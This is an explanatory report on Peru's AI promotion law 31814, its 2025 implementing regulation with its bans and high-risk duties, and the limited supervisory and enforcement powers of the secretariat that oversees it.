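# Peru's AI Law 31814 and the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation

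## What is Law 31814, and how did Peru come to have it?

Law 31814 is a Peruvian law that promotes the use of artificial intelligence (AI) for the country's economic and social development. It consists of a list of principles and five short articles, and is often called Latin America's first AI law. Congress passed it on 25 May 2023, and it appeared in the official gazette on 5 July. The government published the detailed rules on 9 September 2025 in a regulation under the law, Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM. The Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, which belongs to the prime minister's office, is the national authority for both texts.

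### How Peru makes its rules

In Peru, Congress passes laws and the executive writes the regulations that supply the details. After Congress approves a bill, the executive has 15 working days to publish it or return it with objections, as the law firm PRCP explained in *Congreso de la República aprueba ley* (2023). A published law takes effect the next day.

Many laws end by ordering the executive to write a regulation, which supplies the definitions, procedures and deadlines that Congress left open. The president and the ministers concerned approve the regulation by supreme decree. A supreme decree ranks below a law, and Article 118(8) of the constitution bars the president from using one to break or distort the law it develops. Because it ranks lower, a later government can replace it without a vote in Congress. A ministerial resolution, an order signed by a single minister, ranks below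 a supreme decree.

Peru's president heads the government, and a prime minister coordinates the ministers. The prime minister's office is called the Presidency of the Council of Ministers, or PCM. Before the AI law, the secretariat, which is part of the PCM, already led the National Digital Transformation System. An emergency decree had set up this network of public bodies, firms, universities and citizens' groups in 2020.

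### What the law contains

The full text, Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023), opens with six principles. The first, "risk-based security standards", matters most for what came later. It is a single sentence promoting a risk-based approach to the use and development of AI. Congress did not define risk, rank risks or assign anyone to measure them. The next three principles encourage broad participation in the debate on AI policy, the development of rules for the internet, and a "digital society". The fifth makes ethics the basis for working out who is responsible for what. The last, on privacy, is the only one written as a prohibition. It says that AI must not transgress people's privacy, but even here Congress did not specify who has to comply or what happens if they don't.

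The law's aim, under Article 1, is to promote AI as part of the country's digital transformation while putting people and human rights first. In Article 2, Congress declares the promotion of digital talent to be of national interest, along with the development and use of AI in public services, education, health, justice, policing, defence and every other economic and social activity.

A declaration of national interest has less force than its name suggests. Hugo Vertiz Guido, the head of legal affairs at the state science council CONCYTEC, reviewed the bill in September 2022 in *opinión técnico legal de su representada sobre el Proyecto de Ley 2775/2022-CR* (Vertiz Guido, 2022). Relying on an earlier opinion from the justice ministry, Vertiz Guido wrote that such declarations can oblige the state either to spend money or to improve people's lives gradually. Vertiz Guido placed the AI declaration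 in the second category and therefore had no objection to it.

The definitions in Article 3 come from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments have copied, but Congress made a small mistake in borrowing them. It defined "artificial intelligence" as an emerging general-purpose technology with the potential to improve well-being, raise productivity and help with global challenges. This is the OECD's description of what AI might be good for, and nobody could use it to decide whether a given program counts as AI. The OECD's actual definition appears under a separate term, "AI-based system", which means a system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

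The PCM revised both definitions two years later in its regulation, *Decreto Supremo que aprueba el Reglamento de la Ley Nº 31814* (2025). The regulation defines AI as a scientific discipline and an AI-based system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. Those outputs now include "content", so chatbots and image generators plainly fall within the definition. The new wording is close to the definition the OECD updated in 2023.

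Article 4 makes the PCM, acting through the secretariat, the national authority responsible for directing, evaluating and supervising the use and promotion of AI. It also lists six lines of work, including training professionals, building digital infrastructure, opening up public data and encouraging ethical guidelines. Article 5 requires the authority to report to Congress every year on its digital policy and its national AI strategy, and to inform Congress's intelligence committee immediately of any serious threat to national cybersecurity. A final provision gives the executive 90 working days to approve the regulation.

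Law 31814 does not ban any use of AI. It does not require companies that build or sell AI systems to register, test, document or disclose anything, and it sets no fines. Article 4 uses the word "supervise" but grants no power to inspect or punish, which still limits what the secretariat can do.

### From bill to law

The bill was number 2775 (official papers give it the suffix 2022-CR or 2021-CR), and its author was José Cueto Aservi, a congressman for the conservative party Renovación Popular. The official list of votes credits the party's group in Congress, while Congreso de la República's press note *Aprueban el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023) names Cueto personally. According to CONCYTEC, the bill went on 23 August 2022 to the committee on decentralisation and state modernisation, which took the lead, and to the science committee.

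Cueto's original bill had ten articles and was more ambitious in calling for a national high-performance computing centre, run by the secretariat, to serve universities and industry. Vertiz Guido objected that this would cost money, and that Article 79 of the constitution bars members of Congress from creating public spending. The science committee kept the centre anyway in the version it approved unanimously on 7 March 2023. The centre is not in the published law, although PRCP's note on the vote lists it.

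The other item dropped from the bill was a principle called "supervised security", which the risk-based principle replaced. Two weeks after the science committee's vote, the foreign-trade association ComexPerú wrote to Diana Gonzales Delgado, who chaired the lead committee. Its *Carta Nº 69-2023/GG/COMEXPERU* (2023) called the principle ambiguous because the bill did not explain how the state would supervise anything, and warned that the principle could lead to interference with the freedom of enterprise. The letter asked Congress to drop the principle, adopt risk-based standards and use the OECD's definition of AI.

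Congress did all three on the floor on 25 May. The transcript of the sitting, Congreso de la República's *12.ª C Sesión* (2023), records Cueto proposing the changes for much the same reason ComexPerú had given, that AI covers too many technologies to be treated uniformly. The similarity does not prove that the letter was Cueto's source, and Congress ignored other requests in it, such as a cloud-first policy for the state. The change was planned in advance. The paper Gonzales handed in, Congreso de la República's *Texto sustitutorio*, includes a speaking note for use after the debate closed, with the acceptance of Cueto's proposal already written out.

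Only three members spoke in the debate, all in favour: Gonzales, Cueto and the vice-chair of the science committee. Gonzales cited a 2021 report by the UN human rights chief that urged countries to pass laws preventing and reducing the harm AI can do to human rights. The bill had no means of doing that, and Gonzales called it a "first step" that did not exhaust the subject. Cueto argued that a risk-based principle would let later rules fit the nature and context of each technology. This was the most consequential remark of the debate, because the 2025 regulation sorts AI uses by risk, forbidding some and setting conditions on others. The closest thing the law has to a basis for that approach is the one sentence in its principles about risk.

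Congress approved the bill by 104 votes to none, with two abstentions. The transcript also gives the electronic board's count of 94 to none, with three abstentions, taken before nine members added their votes aloud and one switched from abstaining to voting in favour. The final tally matches the official record, Congreso de la República's *Temas tratados en la 12C.a sesión del Pleno del Congreso* (2023). Peruvian bills normally need a second vote, which Congress waived by 102 to none, again with two abstentions. President Dina Boluarte signed the law on 4 July 2023, and the gazette, El Peruano's *Normas Legales* (2023), published it the next day.

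*Ley de IA será un pilar para mejora de servicios públicos*, an article in the Lima Chamber of Commerce's magazine, La Cámara, welcomed the law as a historic milestone but warned that the secretariat would need money and specialists to do what the law required.

### Two years of drafting

The government had ninety working days from the law's entry into force to approve the regulation, a deadline that fell in about mid-November 2023. It approved the regulation on 8 September 2025, almost 22 months late. Congress had set no penalty for missing the deadline.

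The decree's recitals describe the main stages. In 2024, after the deadline had passed, the PCM published a first draft under Ministerial Resolution 132-2024-PCM and took comments from public bodies, firms, civil society and citizens. It held a second consultation for ten working days, from 25 November to 6 December 2024, through Facilita Perú, the state's online platform for filing requests. A government commission that reviews the quality of new rules then cleared the PCM's analysis of the regulation's likely effects.

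It is harder to establish what changed along the way, because the recitals record that comments arrived but not which ones the PCM accepted. Some evidence comes from April 2025, when Anaís Zavala Huaisara, a regulation specialist at the secretariat, appeared before the science committee. According to the minutes, Congreso de la República's *Acta Décima Sexta Sesión Ordinaria* (2025), the regulation was still in preparation, and the draft drew on work by the OECD and UNESCO and on the experience of the European Union and six countries, including Brazil and China. The minutes also list a dozen principles from that draft.

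The list in the minutes doesn't mention human oversight, transparency or accountability, which are all principles in the signed regulation. These three place the greatest demands on whoever builds or runs an AI system. The PCM may have added them in the last months, or the draft may already have contained them, since the minutes introduce the list with "such as".

The scope differs in a similar way. Zavala's summary covered the private sector, universities, civil society and citizens without qualification. The final Article 3 covers those that "make up" the National Digital Transformation System, so which firms it reaches is open to some argument. Here too, the April version may just have been shorter.

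Boluarte signed the decree together with Prime Minister Eduardo Arana, the ministers of education and production, and the health minister, who was standing in as justice minister. The regulation has 36 articles and is several times as long as the law it implements.

Meanwhile, Congress had continued to consider AI legislation. By November 2024 it had 21 active AI bills, according to figures the consultancy Niubox presented at the same committee meeting. One group of these bills would have regulated AI outright. *Comentarios y sugerencias sobre la propuesta* (Almendras Fernandez, 2024) shows that CONCYTEC's lawyers were commenting on a draft by August 2024. A later bill would amend Article 4 of Law 31814, and CONCYTEC sent Congress its view of that bill in March 2026 in *Opinión del Proyecto de Ley N° 13553-2025-CR* (CONCYTEC, 2026).

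### Is it Latin America's first AI law?

In a narrow sense, Peru was the first Latin American country to pass an AI law. Niubox studied eight countries (Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico, Panama and Peru) and found 109 AI bills, of which three had passed, all in Peru. Its sample left out Brazil, the region's largest country. *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026), from the Centre for Studies on Freedom of Expression (CELE) at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, which keeps a database of AI legislation across the region, also describes Peru as the first Latin American country with a specific legal framework for AI. As of June 2026, bills were still before the legislatures of Brazil, Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Ecuador. El Salvador had passed a law to promote AI, after Peru's, but had not yet written a regulation for it.

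Niubox's list of Peruvian AI legislation begins with a 2020 emergency decree, which the executive issued with the force of law. The decree set up a framework for trust in digital services generally, so Law 31814 is still Peru's first statute devoted to AI, but the 2023 law had earlier legislation to build on.

Calling Law 31814 an "AI law" can mislead readers, because the best-known example since 2024 has been the European Union's AI Act, which regulates the people who build and use AI by banning certain uses and putting duties on companies. Law 31814 promotes AI instead. It is addressed mainly to the state, and gives it a goal and an office to pursue it. The law did not require any company in Peru to do anything differently when it took effect on 6 July 2023.

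Law 31814 does little even to promote AI, since it offers developers no tax relief, funding or simpler procedures. Congress passed a law to encourage sport fishing on the same day, and the gazette printed the two one after the other. The fishing law requires the executive to simplify customs and immigration procedures for visiting anglers.

Peru's stronger claim to being first rests on the regulation. CELE criticizes much of the regulation's content but says the important rules are there rather than in the law. It found no other country in the region with both a general AI law and a regulation in force by June 2026. On that evidence, Peru was the first in the region to pass a law promoting AI, in 2023, and the first to adopt binding general rules on its use, in 2025. Those rules, however, are in a supreme decree, which Congress never voted on and any later government can rewrite.

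## Which uses of AI does the regulation forbid, and what does it require of the rest?

The regulation bans six uses of AI, some with exceptions, and puts conditions on a longer list of high-risk uses. All other uses must follow general principles. The category depends on how a system is used. A bank may use face-matching software to confirm a customer's identity, but a shop owner who used the same software to sort passers-by on the street would break the rules. The bans took effect with the rest of the regulation on 22 January 2026, according to *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Osterling, but most of the duties started later.

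### Who has to comply

Article 3 clearly covers public bodies and state-owned companies, but its wording on private firms is open to argument. In May 2024, the digital-rights groups Access Now and Hiperderecho commented on the first draft in *Comentarios al Proyecto de Reglamento de la Ley 31814* (2024). They raised this problem and asked the government to name private companies explicitly, because an AI system can do the same harm whoever owns it.

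The government didn't do so, but the rest of the text makes little sense if the regulation excludes ordinary firms, because it has a chapter of duties for the private sector and a timetable that sorts firms by industry and size. *Regulation governing the use of artificial intelligence in Peru*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, includes the private sector without qualification, and this is the better reading.

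The duties apply to developers, who design, program or train a system, and to implementers, who build it into their operations or deploy it there. A public body can be a developer or an implementer. A user is a person who interacts with the finished system, "actively or passively".

Article 4 exempts personal use from the regulation. It also exempts defence and national security uses, but only if the system respects five of the regulation's principles: fundamental rights, non-discrimination, safety and proportionality, oversight, and accountability. A military system that ignored them would presumably be subject to the regulation, though Article 4 does not specify who would check. Ordinary policing does not seem to be exempt, because the regulation has detailed rules on criminal investigations that would otherwise be pointless. However, the regulation doesn't define national security, so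 the exemption's boundary is open to dispute.

### Three categories of risk

Article 22 describes a prohibited use as one with an irreversible, significant and negative impact on people's rights or well-being. A high-risk use endangers life, dignity, liberty, physical safety or other fundamental rights, but is legal under certain conditions. Any system on neither of the two lists that follow counts as an acceptable risk.

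*IA en el Perú* (León Pacheco, 2025) cites the government's explanatory memorandum to show that the regulation draws on the European Union's AI Act. The memorandum also makes a comparison with Korea, China and Canada. The 2024 draft had four levels of risk, and Access Now and Hiperderecho pointed out that it gave no examples or duties for the lower two. The final version replaces those two with a single category.

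Acceptable-risk systems must still follow the principles in Article 7, which include privacy, respect for copyright, transparency and human oversight. Article 12 also requires digital services supported by AI to take account of the different needs of women, children, older people, people with disabilities and other vulnerable groups. Under Article 26, data-protection law applies to every system.

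The 2024 comments also show that transparency, accountability and human oversight were already in the first draft. That draft required human oversight only when circumstances called for it, but Article 7 now requires it for all AI systems.

Much of this is too general to test. Article 27 tells developers, implementers and even users to behave honestly and ethically, and suggests steps such as forming diverse teams and reducing bias. It is still open to the objection from Access Now and Hiperderecho, which had warned that "ethics" could become a label without effects and wanted the rules to rest on law and human rights instead.

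### The six bans

Article 23 of the decree from the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros prohibits the use of AI to:

- influence people's decisions by deception or manipulation, for instance with subliminal techniques or by exploiting emotional or economic vulnerability;
- create an autonomous capacity to kill, without human supervision, in civilian settings;
- carry out mass surveillance that has no legal basis or that could have a disproportionate effect on fundamental rights;
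- infer ethnic origin, political opinions, union membership, beliefs or sexuality from biometric data, or rate people in ways that lead to discriminatory or disproportionate results and violate their rights;
- identify people biometrically in real time in public spaces, with exceptions;
- predict that a person will commit a crime from a profile or from personality traits.

The manipulation ban became broader during drafting. The 2024 version applied only where considerable harm was likely. Access Now and Hiperderecho wanted that condition removed for subliminal techniques, arguing that bypassing someone's conscious mind is wrong even if it does no harm. The final text has no harm condition, but it also has nothing else to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. CELE argues that the ban could cover a news recommender, a targeted political advert or a chatbot defending a position, depending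 on how the authority reads it. The EU Act at least ties its ban to a harmful decision that the person would not otherwise have made, though CELE thinks that would also be hard to prove.

The regulation forbids mass surveillance that lacks a legal basis or has a disproportionate effect on rights. CELE objects that this could allow any surveillance with a legal basis, and notes that Congress has passed surveillance laws of doubtful compatibility with human rights. The text is somewhat stricter than that, because surveillance that Congress has authorised is still illegal if its effect on rights is disproportionate. CELE has a stronger point about safeguards, because the regulation doesn't require anyone to judge proportionality before surveillance begins. CELE recommends prior approval by a judge and periodic review.

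The regulation bans systems that predict crime, which the first draft had only classed as high-risk. Access Now and Hiperderecho had called for a ban, arguing that criminal profiles undermine the presumption of innocence. Article 23 still allows software that helps a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime that has already taken place. Such software must work from objective, verifiable facts, be transparent and auditable, and have human oversight.

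### Face recognition in public spaces

Biometric identification means comparing someone's face, voice or gait with a database to find out who they are. Article 23 bans doing this in real time in public spaces "for the categorisation of natural persons", with two exceptions.

The first exception covers checks whose only purpose is to authenticate a digital identity, such as a face scan that confirms a customer is the account holder. It narrows the ban only slightly, because the system checks one person's claimed identity and does not need to search a crowd.

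The second exception is for the preliminary investigation of serious crimes, and the list of crimes is long:

- crimes against life, body and health, such as aggravated homicide, contract killing, serious injury and femicide;
- crimes against liberty, including searches for missing people that support investigations of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- crimes against property, such as aggravated robbery and extortion;
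- crimes against the public administration;
- money laundering, drug trafficking and illegal mining;
- crimes against human dignity and sexual freedom, and everything covered by the law against organised crime.

This narrows the ban considerably. Several entries are whole categories of crime, and the words "such as" show that the examples given are not exhaustive. The entry for crimes against the public administration has no examples, so only the word "serious" at the head of the list indicates how grave an offence must be. The EU Act also lets police use live identification to find suspects, and its list overlaps with Peru's on murder, kidnapping, drug trafficking and armed robbery. But the EU Act names particular offences and requires that they carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

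The only real limit on the exception is that there must be an investigation. On its wording, police could not scan a crowd just to see whether they found anything. The regulation leaves open who may approve a search, how long it may last, and what happens to the data of people who walked past. CELE criticises the lack of any requirement for a judge's approval or independent supervision. It warns that the police could use the technology at a protest if some of the participants were under investigation for a listed crime. A live system has to scan everyone in view to find one suspect, so the whole crowd would lose its anonymity. The regulation doesn't mention anonymity, which CELE regards as part of freedom of expression and assembly.

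The regulation's final text doesn't define identification or categorisation, although Access Now and Hiperderecho proposed definitions of both in 2024. Identification establishes who someone is, while categorisation assigns a person to a group. A strict reader could therefore claim that the ban doesn't cover a camera system that identifies people without categorising them. The exceptions count against that reading, since finding a missing person requires only identification. The phrase "real time" leaves a larger gap, because the ban doesn't cover software that searches recorded footage afterwards, and Article 24 doesn't list biometric identification among the high-risk uses.

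The first draft treated all biometric identification as high-risk, while the two groups wanted a complete ban on automated recognition in public spaces. The final rule falls between these positions. It restricts private owners, such as shops and stadiums, to some extent, because neither exception allows them much beyond identity checks. The police can still use the technology, but they need an open investigation into a crime on the list.

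### The high-risk uses

Article 24 allows the following uses under conditions:

- managing critical national assets that support services such as energy, water, transport and banking;
- deciding children's access to a school, assessing their learning or detecting forbidden behaviour in exams, unless the system only complements a teacher's assessment;
- selecting, evaluating, hiring or dismissing workers, and setting their working conditions;
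- deciding who enters or leaves a social programme and in what order, or targeting households;
- assessing people's credit, except to detect financial fraud;
- deciding access to health services;
- guiding screening, diagnosis, treatment or prognosis where the effect on a patient could be significant, setting priorities in emergencies, and evaluating sensitive personal data such as medical records;
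- inferring people's emotions at work or in places of education, except for medical or security reasons.

An exception moves a system down into the acceptable category. The exception for schools is broad, because a supplier could describe most classroom software as a complement to the teacher. The clause also covers only children and adolescents, not adult university students. Peru is more permissive than the EU on emotion recognition, which the EU bans in workplaces and schools with a similar exception.

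The official gazette printed this list with errors. The lettering skips from b) to e), and the clause on emotions follows the one on medical care without its own letter. Two items may have dropped out, or the list may just be misnumbered. The 2024 draft also included AI that helps a court reach decisions or interpret the law and the facts, which the printed version omits. The published text doesn't show whether this omission is related to the missing letters.

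A court's system could still be high-risk under the final item, a catch-all for uses that endanger life, safety, rights, liberty and dignity. To qualify, a use must also be very likely to stigmatise or discriminate, or be very hard for humans to supervise. Developers and implementers largely have to judge this themselves. CELE expects uncertainty because Peru's categories are broader than the EU's detailed lists. A firm in doubt can ask the secretariat whether its system is prohibited or high-risk, but doesn't have to.

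### What high-risk systems require

Article 25 sets out the main duty to the public, which applies to both companies and public bodies. Before people use a high-risk system, these organizations must tell them clearly and simply what it is for, what its main functions are and what kinds of decision it can make. A visible label is one way to do this. If the system makes decisions that affect human rights, the organizations must also explain the criteria and key factors behind the result to the affected users, in language they can follow.

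The human oversight rules are also the same for both sectors. Articles 28 and 31 require staff with enough training not to be swayed by the system's output, and with the ability to stop, correct or invalidate its decisions. The requirement covers decisions with a significant impact in health, education, justice, finance, and access to programmes and basic services. DLA Piper advises that AI used in hiring and dismissal also needs human oversight, but employment is not on the list, so that requirement seems to rest on the general principle in Article 7.

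The rules for public bodies and private firms differ most on impact assessments. Under Article 30, a public body must study a high-risk system's possible effects on fundamental rights before developing or deploying it, and must correct any problems it finds before the final launch. Under Article 32, the assessment is voluntary for private firms. A firm that does one must document its findings and keep the records for at least three years, in case a court or an authority asks for them. The secretariat promotes awards for firms that take part, but a cautious company might skip the assessment to avoid creating records that could be used against it.

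Access Now and Hiperderecho had asked for compulsory assessments before deployment, citing Article 27 of the EU Act. The regulation only partly met their request because it exempts private firms. The EU article, as adopted in 2024, also covers private lenders that use AI to score borrowers, so Peru chose this exemption rather than simply following the European model.

Private firms have one duty that public bodies lack, which is to keep an up-to-date record of how a high-risk system works, its data sources, the logic of its algorithm, and its expected social and ethical effects. This narrows the gap a little, since a firm that skips the assessment still has to write down the effects it expects. Article 28 has no equivalent for the state. It also lacks the 2024 draft's requirement that public bodies send the secretariat a list of their AI systems every three months, for publication. Access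 Now and Hiperderecho had welcomed that requirement and wanted to expand it into a full public register.

### A bank and a welfare agency

A private bank's system for scoring loan applicants and a ministry's system for ranking households for a social programme are both high-risk. The main duties of the bank and the ministry compare as follows.

| Duty | Private bank | State agency |
|---|---|---|
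| Tell people about the system beforehand | Yes (Article 25) | Yes (Article 25) |
| Explain results that affect human rights | Yes (Article 25) | Yes (Article 25) |
| Trained staff who can overrule the system | Yes (Article 31) | Yes (Article 28) |
| Record of data sources and logic | Yes (Article 31) | No equivalent |
| Impact assessment beforehand | Voluntary (Article 32) | Compulsory (Article 30) |
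| Security audits before and during use | No specific duty | Yes (Article 29) |
| Publish source code paid for with public money | Does not apply | Yes (Article 28) |

If the bank buys its scoring model from a software company, the bank is the implementer and the software company is the developer. Article 31 places its duties on "the developer or implementer" without dividing them, so the two would be wise to specify in their contract who keeps the record. The bank's fraud-detection software is outside the high-risk category, even if it runs on the same customer data. Finance was among the first sectors to face these duties, on 10 September 2026, according to *Se publica el reglamento de la ley que promueve el uso* (2025), a memo from the law firm Payet, Rey, Cauvi, Pérez Abogados (PRCP).

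The bank must tell applicants about the AI system before the system scores them, and a trained loan officer must be able to reverse the result. A rejected applicant may be able to demand an explanation, but only if the decision affects human rights, and the regulation doesn't specify whether refusing a loan does. A refusal plainly would if the model marked people down for their ethnic origin. Article 23 would then also prohibit the system, because it bans rating people in ways that produce discriminatory results and violate their rights. A high-risk system can therefore be prohibited because of its results, and a bank that skips the voluntary assessment may not discover the problem.

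Data-protection law might fill part of the gap. In slides on the new data-protection rules, the Gobierno del Perú presents an impact assessment as a preventive measure for handling personal data. However, this assessment covers less than the full range of harm a credit score can do.

Before it starts, the ministry must also assess the ranking system's impact on rights, audit its security, and include the project in its digital-government plan. If it develops the system itself, it must follow ISO/IEC 42001, a technical standard for managing AI. A family that never applied for anything may not realise that it has a rank, but it probably still counts as a "passive" user with a right to notice. The family has no right to see the impact assessment, because Article 30 does not require the ministry to publish it.

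The ministry may also struggle to do the assessment well. The regulation expects each public body's data-governance officer to promote good data to help prevent bias. León Pacheco reports, based on a 2025 government survey, that only 11% of ministries had such an officer. The state's average maturity in managing data was 1.88 on a scale of 1 to 5, according to a draft national data strategy.

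## Who runs the secretariat, and what can it do when the rules are broken?

The Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation supervises compliance with the regulation but cannot fine anyone for violations. It can issue guidelines, ask for information, send warnings and refer cases to other authorities. A private company will generally face a fine only if it has also broken another law, such as the one on personal data. The secretariat's leadership has also been unstable, and at least four people led it between April 2024 and September 2026.

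### Its place in the government

The secretariat is part of the PCM, so it lacks the independence of a separate regulator. The PCM's list of senior officials for 31 March 2026 places it under the secretary-general, alongside the secretariats for public management, integrity and communications. It has three sub-secretariats, which handle digital policy and regulation, technologies and digital security, and digital services and innovation.

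The secretariat has influence outside the PCM because it leads the National Digital Transformation System. Its slides for Congress on Peru's bid to join the OECD, *Recomendaciones Comité de Política Digital (DPC)*, describe its reach as covering both the public and private sectors. The slides concern its role in general and don't interpret Article 3 of the AI regulation, but they suggest that the secretariat would agree with those who think the regulation covers ordinary firms.

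The secretariat also manages the National Centre for Digital Innovation and Artificial Intelligence. Under Article 11 of the regulation, the centre helps public bodies design, train and develop AI systems, looks for public problems that AI might solve, and runs innovation challenges. It works with CONCYTEC on research, the production ministry on business uses and the defence ministry on military ones. The secretariat also runs a sandbox, a controlled environment where developers can test systems under relaxed rules. It may give public bodies, researchers and students access to cloud computing.

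The same office therefore both promotes and polices AI. The overlap is greatest in the sub-secretariat for technologies and digital security, which helps to run the AI centre but must also monitor prohibited and high-risk systems. It could check a ministry's system that it had helped to build, and the regulation has no rule to separate the two jobs.

Public bodies also do much of the supervising themselves. Article 9 makes each body's digital-government committee responsible for directing, evaluating and supervising its important AI projects, so a ministry is the first to check its own systems.

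### Who has led it

Official documents and press reports identify four heads since April 2024.

| Head | Dates and appointment |
|---|---|
| César Vílchez Inga | From 8 April 2024, under Ministerial Resolution 102-2024-PCM; still in post on 11 June 2025 |
| Jaime Honores Coronado | In post on 20 August 2025 |
| Ernesto Carrera Salas (acting) | From 28 February 2026, under Resolution 026-2026-PCM/SG of the PCM's secretary-general; still in post on 31 March 2026 |
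| Ricardo Zapata | In post on 9 September 2026 |

The date of Vílchez's appointment comes from the PCM's list of officials for June 2025, which covers only the people then in office, so it does not show who ran the secretariat for the first nine months after the law's publication. Vílchez is an electronic engineer who had coordinated the state's data-exchange platform, headed the national e-government office from 2017 and later served as under-secretary for digital technologies, according to a biography from CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. Both public consultations on the regulation took place while Vílchez was head.

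Honores had taken over as secretary by 20 August 2025, the date of an appearance before the committee that follows Peru's OECD bid (Congreso de la República, 2025). Richard Marini López replaced Giannina Gamio Franco as the official in charge of digital policy on 26 August, less than two weeks before President Boluarte signed the regulation. Much of the work was presumably complete by then, but the people who would have to interpret the text had not led the drafting.

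Carrera, the acting head from February 2026, also kept running the PCM's own IT office. This was awkward because the secretariat supervises how public bodies use AI, and the PCM is one of them. Two of the three sub-secretaries were also on temporary appointments in March 2026, including Orlando Vásquez Rubio, whose sub-secretariat does the monitoring. But both had held the same posts under Vílchez, so there was less turnover just below the top than the temporary appointments suggest.

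The government above the secretariat also changed repeatedly, with four presidents and five prime ministers between the signing of the regulation and November 2026. Boluarte's successor, José Jerí, was president in February 2026, with Ernesto Álvarez as prime minister. By March José María Balcázar was president, and the Taipei Times (2026) reported that Prime Minister Denisse Miralles had resigned amid local press reports that Congress would reject the cabinet. Luis Arroyo replaced her and in July began the formal handover to president-elect Keiko Fujimori's team, according to Gestión (2026). Luis Galarreta was prime minister by September and still held the post in November, according to Yaya (2026).

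The evidence is mixed on whether policy had to start again each time. After one change of president, Directorio Legislativo, an organisation that tracks Latin American legislatures, thought the government might alter the strategies then in preparation on AI, data and cybersecurity, but expected work connected to OECD membership, including digital transformation, to continue. The cybersecurity strategy went ahead. The secretariat was drafting it under Honores for 2026–2028, and the PCM approved a version for 2026–2030 in November 2026, through Ministerial Resolution 384-2026-PCM. The secretariat will supervise it, according to Correo's *PCM aprueba Estrategia Nacional de Ciberseguridad 2026-2030 para proteger activos digitales* (2026).

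The wider civil service also changed less than the cabinet did. The Instituto de Estudios Peruanos' *Continuidad en el aparato del Estado* (2026) counted 470 senior appointments by Fujimori's government as of August 2026, fewer than half of what the government needed to control the executive. It found that only 21% of the appointees were new to posts at that level and that many came from the networks of earlier governments. Frequent changes at the top probably slow decisions more than they reverse them, but a secretariat without a permanent head is also poorly placed to confront a ministry or a large company.

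### What Zapata wants to do

Zapata set out the secretariat's priorities at an AI summit in Lima, according to the state news agency Andina's *Peru seeks to establish itself as one of the region's AI benchmarks* (2026). Zapata called AI a "fundamental axis" of economic development and competitiveness, and wanted Peru to become one of the region's leaders in it. The concrete projects were a programme with the health ministry to make better use of medical data, and a "zero-paper" policy to digitise government documents. At the same event, Galarreta and the US ambassador signed a memorandum on AI cooperation.

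Andina published its report on 9 September 2026, the day before the regulation's first duties for companies and state bodies took effect. The article doesn't mention those duties, prohibited uses or complaints. Zapata came closest in saying that AI policy included a "public governance component" to make government more transparent and allow closer evaluation by citizens and businesses. The omission proves little, since a speech to technology companies would naturally focus on growth.

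### What powers it has

The secretariat's most important powers are over what the rules mean. Article 8 of the decree from the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros lets it approve guidelines and standards, and issue binding opinions on the scope and interpretation of AI rules. The secretariat's head can issue the supplementary rules by secretarial resolution, without a minister's signature.

These powers matter because the regulation is vague in many places. A binding opinion could settle which private firms the regulation covers, or whether the ban on live face recognition applies to a system that identifies people without sorting them into groups. The secretariat could also narrow the manipulation ban to clearly exclude ordinary advertising. But the regulation does not specify whom an opinion binds, and an opinion presumably could not stop a court from reading the text differently. A later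 head of the secretariat could also change its interpretation.

Its powers to investigate are weaker. Under Article 35, the sub-secretariat for technologies and digital security monitors prohibited and high-risk systems "with a preventive approach", through the National Digital Security Centre. It can:

- ask for information about how a system works and what risks it poses;
- ask for information to check compliance with the regulation;
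- send recommendations and technical alerts;
- coordinate with the teams that respond to digital security incidents.

The regulation doesn't authorise the secretariat to enter a company's premises, test a system itself or order anyone to switch one off. It also sets no penalty for ignoring a request for information. This is a serious weakness, because the secretariat may need the company's records to find out whether a system is prohibited. Private firms must keep a record of how each high-risk system works, but the secretariat cannot itself force a firm to hand over that record.

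The secretariat must refer breaches it finds to other authorities. Under Article 34, it reports officials who fail to implement the regulation to the Comptroller General, the state's auditor. It reports suspected violations of intellectual property, data protection, other fundamental rights or existing legislation to whichever authority can investigate and punish them. Enforcement is more direct against the state than against companies, because an official can be reported to the Comptroller just for failing to apply the AI regulation, while a case against a company needs an authority that has its own law to apply.

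Under Peru's general law on administrative procedure, only a norm with the rank of law can give a public body the power to punish. Law 31814 does not give the secretariat that power, and the PCM could not have created it by listing fines in the regulation. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for violating its bans.

The secretariat also received no extra money for the job. Article 2 of the decree requires every public body involved to pay for the regulation out of its existing budget, "without demanding additional resources" from the treasury. The secretariat does have some outside finance, as a PCM budget resolution (2025) refers to a loan, contract 5834/OC-PE, for "Digital Transformation with Equity", a project the PCM carries out through the secretariat. But the loan is for a particular investment project, so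 it does not replace a permanent budget for supervising AI.

### From a complaint to a penalty

Suppose a bank rejects a loan application, and the applicant later learns that an AI system produced the credit score. The bank never mentioned the system, although Article 25 requires it to tell applicants beforehand.

The applicant can report this through the government's online AI channel, which the secretariat runs. Article 36 lets anyone raise an alert there about a prohibited use or a breach of a developer's or implementer's duties, even if it did not affect them. Children can raise alerts through a parent or guardian. The regulation leaves the secretariat to set the procedure for handling alerts. It sets no deadline for a reply and gives the applicant no right to learn the outcome.

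The secretariat can then ask the bank how the system works and recommend that it start informing applicants. If the bank agrees, the case may end there, as intended under the regulation's preventive approach.

If the bank refuses, the secretariat must pass the case on if it sees an effect on fundamental rights, for example if the model lowered people's scores because of their ethnic origin. Article 8 also requires the secretariat to report breaches of the regulation to "the competent authorities", but the regulation doesn't identify an authority that can punish a missing AI notice, so the secretariat would have to find one whose own law covers the same facts.

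For the bank, there are two main candidates:

- **The National Data Protection Authority**, part of the justice ministry, can impose fines under the Personal Data Protection Law (Law 29733). Article 26 of the AI regulation expressly refers to that law's penalties. The authority would need to find that the bank had misused the applicant's data, for instance by feeding the model information it had no right to use.
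- **Indecopi**, the agency for consumer protection, competition and intellectual property, can impose fines under the Consumer Code (Law 29571). It might treat the missing notice as a failure to inform a customer, or a biased score as discrimination. It also enforces copyright, which would matter more to a company that trained a model on protected works.

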